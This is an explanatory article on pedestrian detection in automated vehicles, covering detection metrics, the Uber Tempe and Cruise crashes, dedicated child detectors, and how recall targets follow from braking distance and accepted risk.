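# Pedestrian Detection in Automated Vehicles: Dedicated Models, Recall Targets and the Safety Case for Rare Encounters

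## How a vehicle detects people and what counts as a miss

Pedestrian detection means finding people in a vehicle's sensor data early enough for the vehicle to avoid hitting them. Two kinds of system depend on it. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the human driver has not reacted. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, as in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that nearly all new cars, vans and pickups sold in the United States now have AEB, and that current versions can typically detect pedestrians. Robotaxis are far fewer, but one operator, Waymo (2026), reported nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026.

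### From sensor to brake

A camera records colour and fine detail, which makes it the sensor for traffic lights and road signs, but it depends on light from the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. Radar does much the same with radio waves, but it also measures speed and keeps working in rain and snow. Waymo uses all three so that lidar and radar can compensate when weather limits a camera's view. Developers disagree about whether the extra sensors are necessary. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while a Waymo vice president called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025).

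Software then turns the measurements into an action in several stages. A detector marks where objects are, and a classifier labels each one as a pedestrian, a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. A tracker links the detections of each object over time to calculate its speed and heading. A prediction stage uses these to estimate where the object will go, and a planner chooses a path and speed for the vehicle. Waymo's planner does this many times per second. Finally, the vehicle steers or brakes.

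In many camera systems, one neural network both detects and classifies objects. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the detector in their simulated pedestrian-braking system, does this. YOLO divides the image into a grid. Each cell proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score, and the network predicts a class for the object in each box. YOLO then uses the overlap between boxes to judge which ones mark the same object, and discards the redundant ones.

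A fatal crash left an unusually detailed public record of how one pedestrian passed through these stages. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own ADS killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no fault in any of them.

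Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, using lidar data, it reclassified her as "other", the class for unknown objects. At 4.2 seconds it changed the label back to "vehicle", then alternated between the two for more than a second. The label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. For most of this time, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, both of which would keep her out of the car's way. At 1.2 seconds it first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, but by then a plan to steer around her no longer worked. The software held back braking for one second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before it struck her at 39 mph.

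The system had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 5.6 seconds before impact, or even 2.5 seconds before, would have left enough room.

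### Four kinds of failure

In the simplest kind of failure, which is not what happened in Tempe, the detector does not report a person at all. Unless another sensor detects the person, every later stage runs without that information and the vehicle continues as if no one were there.

Misclassifying a person can lead to a wrong prediction of where they will go. Uber's software predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other", which had no assigned goal, as stationary. It had no explicit goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk either, but it could predict a crossing from the person's observed movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In the sequence the NTSB published, the software never classified the woman who was struck as a pedestrian.

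Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object. The software initially registered no sideways motion for each new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's position history when its label changes.

Even a person the system has detected, classified and tracked is in danger if the vehicle responds badly. Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay in Tempe because it was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to verify the hazard or for the human operator to take over. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres in one second. Uber also changed a design rule that, once the second had passed, prevented full braking if it could only soften a crash and not avoid it.

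One episode can involve several of these failures. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a different bad response made a failure of perception worse. A human driver's car threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise described the mistaken attempt to pull over in its safety recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The engineering firm Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and that the system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

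A test on still images checks only the detector and its labels, so it cannot reveal a tracker that discards history or a planner that waits too long. Borg and colleagues therefore ran their braking system in a simulator, citing earlier work that found many safety violations do not show up when the model is tested alone.

### Counting hits, misses and false detections

To score a detector, developers compare its boxes with reference boxes that mark every real person in a set of test images. The two will almost never coincide exactly, so the comparison needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

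IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a detection overlaps a real object, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Under the convention in *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a detection is a true positive if it has the right class, its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, typically 0.5, and no earlier detection has matched that object. Any other detection is a false positive. A real object with no matching detection is a false negative, which here means a missed pedestrian.

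Under these rules, the same error in pixels can count as a detection for a large box and a miss for a small one. If an adult's reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 pixels and the combined area 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 the adult counts as found. For a child, or an adult twice as far away, with a reference box of 20 by 50 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.33. At the same threshold, the detector has missed the child and produced a false positive, although its box partly covers her. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, 2020) uses a threshold of 0.3 in a worked example, and at that threshold the child counts as found. A figure for missed pedestrians is therefore hard to interpret without the IoU threshold.

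A pedestrian labeled as a cyclist counts as a miss for the pedestrian class, even if the box fits well. By that rule, the woman in Tempe would count as missed for the entire 5.6 seconds. If a detector draws two boxes around one person, the extra box is a false positive under the definitions in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), though it would hardly change how a vehicle brakes.

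Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real, or true positives divided by all detections. False positives per image is the average number of wrong detections per camera frame.

Suppose 200 test images contain 100 pedestrians, and a detector finds 95 of them and makes 10 false detections. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 95 out of 105, or about 90%. These figures hold for one setting of the confidence threshold, the score above which the system acts on a detection. If the developer lowers the threshold, the system also acts on detections it previously ignored. Some mark real people, but many do not. The right-hand column below uses invented but plausible numbers for the same detector on the same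 images.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found (true positives) | 95 | 98 |
| Pedestrians missed (false negatives) | 5 | 2 |
| False detections (false positives) | 10 | 40 |
| Recall | 95% | 98% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 2% |
| Precision | 90% | 71% |
| False positives per image | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Finding three more people in every hundred raises recall by three percentage points and cuts the number of missed people by more than half. It also quadruples false detections, from 0.05 to 0.20 per image. At ten frames a second, that is an increase from one every two seconds to two every second. A vehicle that braked for each of them could not be driven. Developers can require an object to persist over several frames before the vehicle reacts, which removes many false detections but delays the reaction. If a false detection still triggers the brakes, the result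 is ghost braking, or emergency braking with no person in the way.

Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because it recovers only those people for whom the detector produced an adequate box with a low score. In an example by Padilla and colleagues, a detector proposes 24 boxes for 15 real objects. Accepting only boxes that score 70% or more finds 3 objects, with 7 false positives. Accepting every box finds 7 objects, with 17 false positives. The detector never produced an adequate box for the other 8, so no threshold would detect them, and finding them would take a better detector or another sensor.

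Detection results do not include a count of true negatives. In a medical test, a true negative is a healthy patient with a negative result, and a clinic can count such patients. But a detector could place a box anywhere in an image, at any size, so the boxes it rightly did not draw cannot be counted, as Padilla and colleagues point out. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) gives the same reason for scoring detectors by precision and recall. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, and the false positive rate used in medicine both require a count of true negatives, so neither is meaningful here.

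Precision can also mislead, because it falls when pedestrians are rarer even if the detector hasn't changed. If the detector in the left-hand column is run on 10,000 images of quieter roads containing 100 people, and makes false detections at the same rate per image, it still finds 95 people but makes 500 false detections. Its precision drops from 90% to 16%, while its false positives per image stay at 0.05. False positives per image is therefore a steadier guide to how often a vehicle will meet a false alarm. Pedestrian detection benchmarks calculate their summary scores from these same counts.

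### With and without a driver

The consequences of a miss depend on who else is watching the road. NHTSA describes automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a system that detects an imminent crash and brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. The international standard on the levels of driving automation, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, excludes AEB from those levels because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driving to the human.

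Suppose that a driver fails to react to one in 1,000 people who step into the road, and that the AEB system misses one person in ten. If the two failures are independent, the car brakes for all but one in 10,000. If an ADS uses the same detector and has no other means of finding people, the vehicle fails to brake for one in ten. Assuming independence favors AEB, since darkness or a parked van can hide a person from both driver and camera, but the gap is still large. False alarms are a greater concern for AEB, because ghost braking interrupts a driver who may have been doing nothing wrong and can surprise the driver behind. NHTSA asked for data on this risk when it proposed to delay its AEB standard in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026). An AEB developer can therefore justify a higher confidence threshold than an ADS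 developer can.

Uber's test car, a Volvo, fell between the two because its ADS did all the driving, but the design left emergencies to a human operator. The operator spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down, away from the road. The car's factory-fitted AEB was inactive whenever the ADS was being tested. A driverless vehicle has no human operator to handle emergencies. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for ADSs, which requires them to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

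No ADS has to meet that standard everywhere. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a developer designs a system, a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering body SAE. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph, at any hour, but excluded heavy rain and snow. According to guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely inside its ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

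BSI's *safety case* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation takes this approach. A detector's recall within its ODD can be one piece of evidence for such an argument.

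## Why pedestrians and children are given their own models

A detector that covers every kind of object on the road can score well overall and still miss many of the people, so developers have often handled pedestrians separately from other objects, and sometimes children separately from adults. Waymo once had a model just for pedestrians, one of many specialised models that it gradually replaced with fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The reasons for treating pedestrians separately still apply, but they are stronger reasons for a separate requirement and a separate test than for a separate neural network.

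### The design argument

A vehicle that fails to detect a traffic cone may scrape its bumper, but one that fails to detect a child may kill her. Training does not reflect this difference unless the developer intervenes. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal settings to reduce the loss, a single number that adds up its errors over all the training examples. In the simplest version, an error on a cone adds as much to the loss as an error of the same size on a child.

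Unequal costs also call for different confidence thresholds. Suppose a detection's score equals the probability that a person is really there. Braking is the better choice if that probability, times the cost of hitting someone, exceeds the probability of a false detection, times the cost of braking for nothing. The two sides balance at:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

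If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the detection threshold should be 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold should be 1%. A single threshold for cones and children will therefore be wrong for at least one of them. In real detectors the scores are not true probabilities, and this works against children. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) points out that rare classes get lower scores on average than common ones, so a shared threshold tends to reject more of them.

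Children are rare in driving data. In nuScenes, the public dataset on which Ma and colleagues ran most of their tests, adults have more than 50,000 labels and children fewer than 5,000. A network trained on it has few chances to learn how children look when they run, crouch or stand half hidden. Errors on children also carry little weight in training. If children are one object in 100 and the network is equally inaccurate on every object, they account for 1% of the loss, and a small improvement on cars will reduce the loss more than a large improvement on children.

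An overall score can hide how well a detector finds children. The table below uses invented numbers for two versions of a detector, tested on 100,000 objects of which 1% are children.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects found, out of 99,000 | 94,050 (95%) | 95,040 (96%) |
| Children found, out of 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 500 (50%) |
| All objects found, out of 100,000 | 95,000 (95.0%) | 95,540 (95.5%) |

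A developer who looked only at the bottom row would release version B, which misses ten times as many children as version A. Even if version B found no children, its overall recall would still match version A's.

Many benchmarks score each class separately and then average over the classes, which gives children as much weight as cars only if "child" is its own class. The standard nuScenes benchmark puts adults, children, police officers and construction workers into a single pedestrian class, which is mostly adults. On that benchmark, the lidar detector CenterPoint had an average precision (AP) of 87.7 for pedestrians. AP combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ma and colleagues retrained CenterPoint to label adults and children separately, it scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children.

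Despite that 0.1, CenterPoint probably detected many of the children but labelled them adults, which counts as a miss for the child class. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confuse a rare class with the dominant class in its group, and CenterPoint's recall for the pedestrian group as a whole was 95.5%. But adults dominate that figure too, so it does not show how many children the detector missed outright. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends that comparisons of detectors for vehicles report each class separately.

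If pedestrian detection has its own component, the developer can write a requirement for it, collect data and set a threshold to meet that requirement, and test the result without running the rest of the vehicle. If that component is also a separate network, the developer can retrain the cone detector without changing pedestrian recall. In a shared network, any retraining can change pedestrian recall.

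### Forms of specialisation

The most complete form is a standalone detector, a network that looks only for pedestrians, like the one in Borg and colleagues' simulated braking system. The developer can train, freeze and test it alone, but the vehicle has to run an extra network. Ma and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of the extra time and memory this takes, although they paired CenterPoint with a general camera detector rather than a pedestrian one. CenterPoint alone took 323 milliseconds. Running the camera detector afterwards brought the total to 603 milliseconds, while running both at once kept it at 323 but raised memory use from 4 to 11 gigabytes. A vehicle would need much faster software than this research code, but its developer would still have to choose between more time and more hardware. A standalone detector also adds its own false alarms, and if it shares a camera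 with the main detector, glare can make both fail.

A dedicated output head for pedestrians adds little computing time compared with a separate model, because it reuses most of the detection network. This shared part, the backbone, turns sensor data into features such as shapes and textures, and small sets of final layers, the heads, turn those features into labelled boxes. A pedestrian head therefore also shares the backbone's failures. If the features contain no trace of a child in deep shadow, no head can detect her. A large head can also overfit rare classes, meaning that it memorises the few training examples and does poorly on new ones. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, found that this happens easily when a head has several layers for each class, and they switched to one shared head with a single layer per class.

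A second-stage classifier labels each person the detector has found as a child or an adult. It runs only on people already found, so it needs little computation on a quiet road but cannot recover anyone the detector missed. Size in the image is a poor guide to age. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away and a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away are both 60 pixels tall. The classifier therefore needs either the distance or enough of the surroundings to estimate it. Ma and colleagues cropped camera images around CenterPoint's detections and tested a classifier that sorted the crops into all 18 of their classes. The average score fell from 39.2 to 34.0, probably because cropping removed useful context, although the score for the rarest classes rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.3.

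Developers can also keep the same network and change how they train it. If children are 1% of objects, weighting errors on children 20 times as heavily raises their share of the loss from 1% to about 17%. Resampling has a similar effect by showing the network images of rare objects more often. Neither method adds computing time in the vehicle. But resampling makes rare classes look more common than they are, and Peri and colleagues warn that it produces more false positives for those classes.

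The reported gains from such methods are modest. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) chose which lidar frames to repeat in training based on how rare the objects in them were and how well the lidar had captured them. In one pair of training runs, AP rose from 30.6 to 35.9 for bicycles and from 55.2 to 56.3 on average over all classes. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generated synthetic examples of rare classes, with matching camera and lidar data, and improved detection of those classes on two datasets. Lowering the confidence threshold only for pedestrians raises recall without retraining, but it also increases false alarms.

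An independent parallel channel can help when the sensor itself fails, which none of these methods can do. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one subsystem that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone, each of which has to detect everything. If each channel misses one person in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. Mobileye argues from this that it can validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that merges its sensors early would need hundreds of millions. But if parked vans hide one person in 10,000 from both channels, the joint miss rate cannot fall below one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The channels may also differ in quality. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Mobileye acknowledges that radar is less precise than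 cameras at telling pedestrians from other obstacles.

The rates of misses and false alarms depend on how the vehicle combines the channels. If either channel can trigger the brakes, misses become rarer, but the false alarms from both add up. If both must agree, false alarms fall, but the vehicle won't brake for a person whom either channel misses. Ma and colleagues' combined detector discards any camera detection that has no lidar match, and it misses some heavily hidden cars that the camera found but the lidar did not.

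### Why recognise a child as a child

Distinguishing children from adults matters mainly while the person is still on the pavement and the vehicle can choose its speed and position. It hardly matters for emergency braking once the person is in the road. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) quotes a monthly report in which Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, explained that children may suddenly dart across the road and that parked cars easily hide them. In 2019 Waymo wrote that its vehicles drove more conservatively around children because it expected them to behave less predictably than adults.

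If the prediction stage classifies a pedestrian as a child, it can allow for a sudden run into the road, and the planner can slow down or leave more room. A car that starts to brake after half a second and slows at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 30 mph, but only about 10 from 20 mph. A car that passes a child at 30 mph because it misclassified her as an adult may detect her in every frame and still hit her when she runs out. Neither Google nor Waymo said how much slower its cars drove near children or how much clearance they left. Cruise's robotaxis lacked a dedicated child classifier.

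Missing a person altogether is the most serious mistake. Peri and colleagues scored their detectors on the principle that labelling a child "adult" is better than not detecting the child, although the wrong label still removes the extra margin the vehicle would give a child. A developer therefore needs very high recall for people of any age and a separate requirement for the "child" label. The threshold for that label can be low, because mistaking an adult for a child only makes the vehicle more cautious and delays it by a few seconds.

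However, recognising a child in time is hard. Ma and colleagues' best combination of camera and lidar scored 37.0 for children within 30 metres and 1.5 for those farther away. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, so a system that performed like this would often have little time to slow down as a precaution.

### The case for shared and general models

Adults and children have similar shapes and movements, so a network can learn a good deal about children from tens of thousands of adults. A model trained only on children would lose that advantage. When Ma and colleagues replaced CenterPoint's separate heads for groups of classes with one shared head, the average score over all classes rose from 31.2 to 39.2. The score for emergency vehicles rose from 0.1 to 10.3 and the score for strollers from 0.1 to 4.3, but the score for children stayed at 0.1.

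The large gain for children, to a score of 32.1, came from combining CenterPoint with a camera detector that had broader training. Training that detector on data from outside nuScenes raised the average for the rarest classes from 16.9 to 23.5, which was part of their overall improvement. *FOMO-3D* (2026) reports a similar result. Its detector uses OWL, a general vision model, and did worse on rare classes when a detector trained on driving images replaced OWL. In these cases, broad training data probably helped rare classes more than a dedicated model trained on a few thousand examples would have. *SemLT3D* (2026) instead specialises within a shared network, sending each possible object to one of several specialised sub-networks according to what the object appears to be.

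A direct comparison of pedestrian detectors with general ones gives no clear winner. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector, on images of nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, pedestrian detectors had both the lowest and highest miss rates, with Cascade R-CNN missing 5.6% of people and MGAN missing 41.9%. The two unmodified versions of YOLOv12 missed 19% and 20%. Extra training on pedestrian images raised the smaller version's miss rate from 20% to 23% at that threshold, but lowered it from 5.9% to 3.4% when detections counted regardless of confidence score.

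These figures show that a pedestrian detector does not necessarily miss fewer people than a general one. They do not rank the detectors fairly, because they come without false alarm rates and a score of 0.25 may mean different things for different detectors. Training only on pedestrians may also make a detector perform worse in a new city. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025) cites earlier studies in which general detectors performed better on unfamiliar datasets than detectors trained only on pedestrians.

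Waymo adds a practical objection. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that "becomes unmaintainable at scale". The company now prefers a few large models that learn from all its data.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A vehicle can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Class-agnostic detection aims to detect anything that takes up space. An occupancy network, for example, divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and predicts which ones are occupied. Tesla presented such networks in 2022, and Teslarati used the example of a UFO crashing in front of the car to illustrate the aim that the software should react safely even to unfamiliar objects. A child in a dinosaur costume also occupies cells, even if no classifier recognises her.

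A map of occupied cells protects people against one kind of failure, but it does not replace recognition. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman in time, but whenever it labelled her "other", it assumed she would stay put. The map has the same weakness unless the software also tracks how the occupied cells move. It also gives the vehicle no reason to slow down for a child on the pavement, and it can raise false alarms because a drifting plastic bag fills cells too.

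### Driving models with no pedestrian output

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. If it doesn't also output pedestrian detections, testers have nothing to compare with the real people in the scene, and recall is undefined. They can still count how often the vehicle yields, but when it fails to yield, they can't tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and responded wrongly. The vehicle may also slow for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian. A developer can add an output that lists pedestrians, but then has to show that the driving decisions depend on it.

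Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, have moved in this direction. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company's old modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task, and a Wayve employee told Tech Brew (2025) that the model learns how to respond to people from "millions and millions of examples of pedestrians". Wayve's system diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

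Mobileye takes the opposite position. Its *Compound AI* (2025) argues for several purpose-built models, with sensing, planning and acting kept apart, but does not specify whether pedestrians have their own model. The company warns elsewhere that the decisions of end-to-end systems can be hard to interpret and validate. NVIDIA combines the two approaches, running a safety-certified perception and planning system beside an end-to-end model. Its Alpamayo 2 Super model produces a written account of its reasoning along with each path, which NVIDIA says can help engineers trace a failure to perception, reasoning or action. Engineers cannot use this account to calculate recall, because it covers what mattered to the decision and does not list everyone in view.

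Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps an intermediate output that engineers can measure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one large model whose faster part combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a set of objects. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether that set is complete. Developers can therefore set and test a recall target for pedestrians without building a separate network for them. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since stricter standards would favour the developer with the longest record.

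A separate layer checks each path that Waymo's model proposes before the vehicle follows it. How much this protects a pedestrian the model has missed depends on where the layer gets its information. Waymo says the part of the model that proposes paths also produces signals for checking them, so the model and the layer could share some failures. The company has not explained what else the layer uses. In these descriptions of their systems, none of the five developers gives a recall target for pedestrians or for children.

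## How a recall target is derived from hazards, braking distance and acceptable risk

A recall target specifies how often a detector may miss a person, within what distance and over what period. Developers can derive these numbers from the harm a miss can cause, the distance the car needs to stop, and the number of collisions that society will accept. Testing the detector cannot supply them, because a test only measures how well the detector performs.

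### Two hazards, with and without a driver

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that overlooks a crouching child even though no part is faulty.

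Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could do harm, and controllability is how likely the driver or someone else is to prevent that harm. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development has to be. A potentially fatal hazard in a very common situation gets level B if at least 99% of drivers could prevent the harm, and level D if fewer than 90% could.

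For their simulated AEB system, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and they rated its controllability as very low because the driver cannot counteract it.

The rating for a missed pedestrian no longer holds without a driver, because nobody in the car can brake and a small child may not be able to jump clear. On the ISO 26262 scale, a hazard that goes from easily controllable to uncontrollable can rise from B to D, even if nothing else changes. Ghost braking was already close to uncontrollable, so its rating stays almost the same.

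An ASIL sets how rigorous the development work must be, but it doesn't specify whether recall should be 99% or 99.99%. Developers can derive that figure from the acceptance criterion, a limit on the remaining risk that ISO 21448 requires them to set. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes the steps. Developers list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously and set aside any that are harmless or that people can generally control. For each remaining behaviour, they pick a benchmark, such as the crash rate of human drivers, and use it to derive the highest acceptable rate of harm. They then convert that rate into a validation target that they can check by testing.

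### Where recall has to hold

A requirement for pedestrian detection should include a range, and limits on timing and uncertainty, for each driving situation, according to Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. The range follows from the stopping distance, which includes the ground the car covers before the brakes act:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

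Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) takes half a second to detect a person and apply the brakes, then slows at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 20.7 metres to stop, of which it covers 6.9 before braking and 13.8 while braking. If a child runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car has 8.1 metres left when the brakes act and hits her at about 32 km/h, even with perfect detection. No recall target can prevent this collision, but driving at 40 km/h would, because the car would then stop in 14.4 metres.

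Recall inside 20.7 metres still matters because braking cuts the impact speed from 50 km/h to 32 km/h. But the car can avoid a collision only if the detector finds the pedestrian before that point. If it misses them for an extra half-second at 20.7 metres, the car hits them at roughly 35 km/h instead of stopping in time.

The result is sensitive to the braking rate. A pedestrian simulation in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) also uses 7 metres per second squared as the maximum. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) assume a car that can brake at only 2.86 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car in the example would need 41 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and the detector would have to work at twice the distance required at 7 metres per second squared.

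A developer may also want the car to stop comfortably. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires detection at 50 metres from a crossing, the distance it gives for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road. It assumes that braking slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. At that steady rate, the car would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would be a useful allowance for delay, but the paper does not present it as one.

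Borg and colleagues started from time instead of distance, requiring their detector to work once the time to collision (TTC) falls below four seconds. They took this threshold from an earlier system and then checked it against braking distances. At their system's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. With the delay and braking rate in the example above, it would need 37 metres to stop, so the threshold leaves about two seconds to spare.

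### The risk budget

Physics determines where the detector has to find people, but not how many it may miss. For that, a developer can work backwards from an accepted number of collisions. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example in ISO 21448 that splits the rate of collisions from missed objects into how often an object is present and how likely the system is to miss it. Adding the chance that a miss does harm gives a budget:

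allowed miss probability per encounter = accepted collision rate ÷ (encounter rate × chance that a miss ends in a collision)

Suppose, for illustration, that society accepts one pedestrian collision per 300 million miles, a distance that also appears in an estimate by Cruise. Assume also that a car has one critical encounter, in which it has to react to someone in its path, every 10,000 miles, and that half of all misses end in a collision because in the other half the person stops or gets clear.

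In 300 million miles, the car has 30,000 critical encounters. One collision is acceptable over that distance, and on average one in two misses causes a collision, so the detector may miss two people in 30,000 encounters, or 1 in 15,000. Per-encounter recall must therefore be at least 99.993%, and verifying this would take tens of thousands of encounters.

The target's accuracy depends on its inputs. If critical encounters happen every 1,000 miles instead of every 10,000, the allowed miss rate falls to 1 in 150,000 encounters. The accepted collision rate and the encounter rate should therefore come from the same kinds of road. A national crash rate includes long stretches of motorway with almost no pedestrians, so it should not be combined with the encounter rate of a robotaxi in a city centre.

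The vehicle's own behaviour also affects the inputs. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a continuously automated system influences the situations it gets into. A car that slows down outside schools will have fewer critical encounters and more time to recover from a miss, so its developer could justify a lower recall target than the developer of a faster car. The risk budget also has to cover other causes of collisions. If half is allocated to planning errors and brake failures, the detector can miss at most 1 person in 30,000.

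Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, apply this reasoning to cars following other vehicles on German motorways. Motorway traffic there had 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. They calculated from drone recordings that a car spends about a fifth of its time close enough to a braking or slower vehicle for a miss to cause a crash. If a developer wants no more than one severe crash per million hours, about eight times better than human drivers, their table allows five serious misses in that time, although their text also gives ten.

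They also ran the calculation in reverse, from recall to crash rate, and estimated that a lidar-only research detector with about 90% recall would cause a severe crash every 25 minutes. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats every undetected vehicle as stationary and counts each missed frame as a separate error. It is also based on just 17 missed frames. Even so, it suggests that a detector with respectable recall on a benchmark can be far from safe if nothing else in the vehicle makes up for its misses.

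### From encounters to frames

Developers usually test detectors on single frames, so they have to convert a per-encounter target into a per-frame one. The conversion depends on how many detections the car needs before it brakes. Suppose the car has five frames to detect a person, or half a second at ten frames per second, and each miss is independent of the others. If one detection is enough, the car fails only when the detector misses the person in all five frames, so a per-frame miss rate of 10% gives a per-encounter miss rate of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

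The table below shows the per-frame recall needed to miss at most 1 person in 15,000 under different braking rules. The right-hand column shows the chance of ghost braking over five frames with nobody in them, assuming each frame independently has a 5% chance of a false detection in the same place.

| Detections needed in five frames | Per-frame recall needed | Chance of ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
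| 1 | 85.4% | 23% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 99.9987% | 0.00003% |

The same safety target can therefore require a per-frame recall of 85% or almost 100%, depending on the braking rule.

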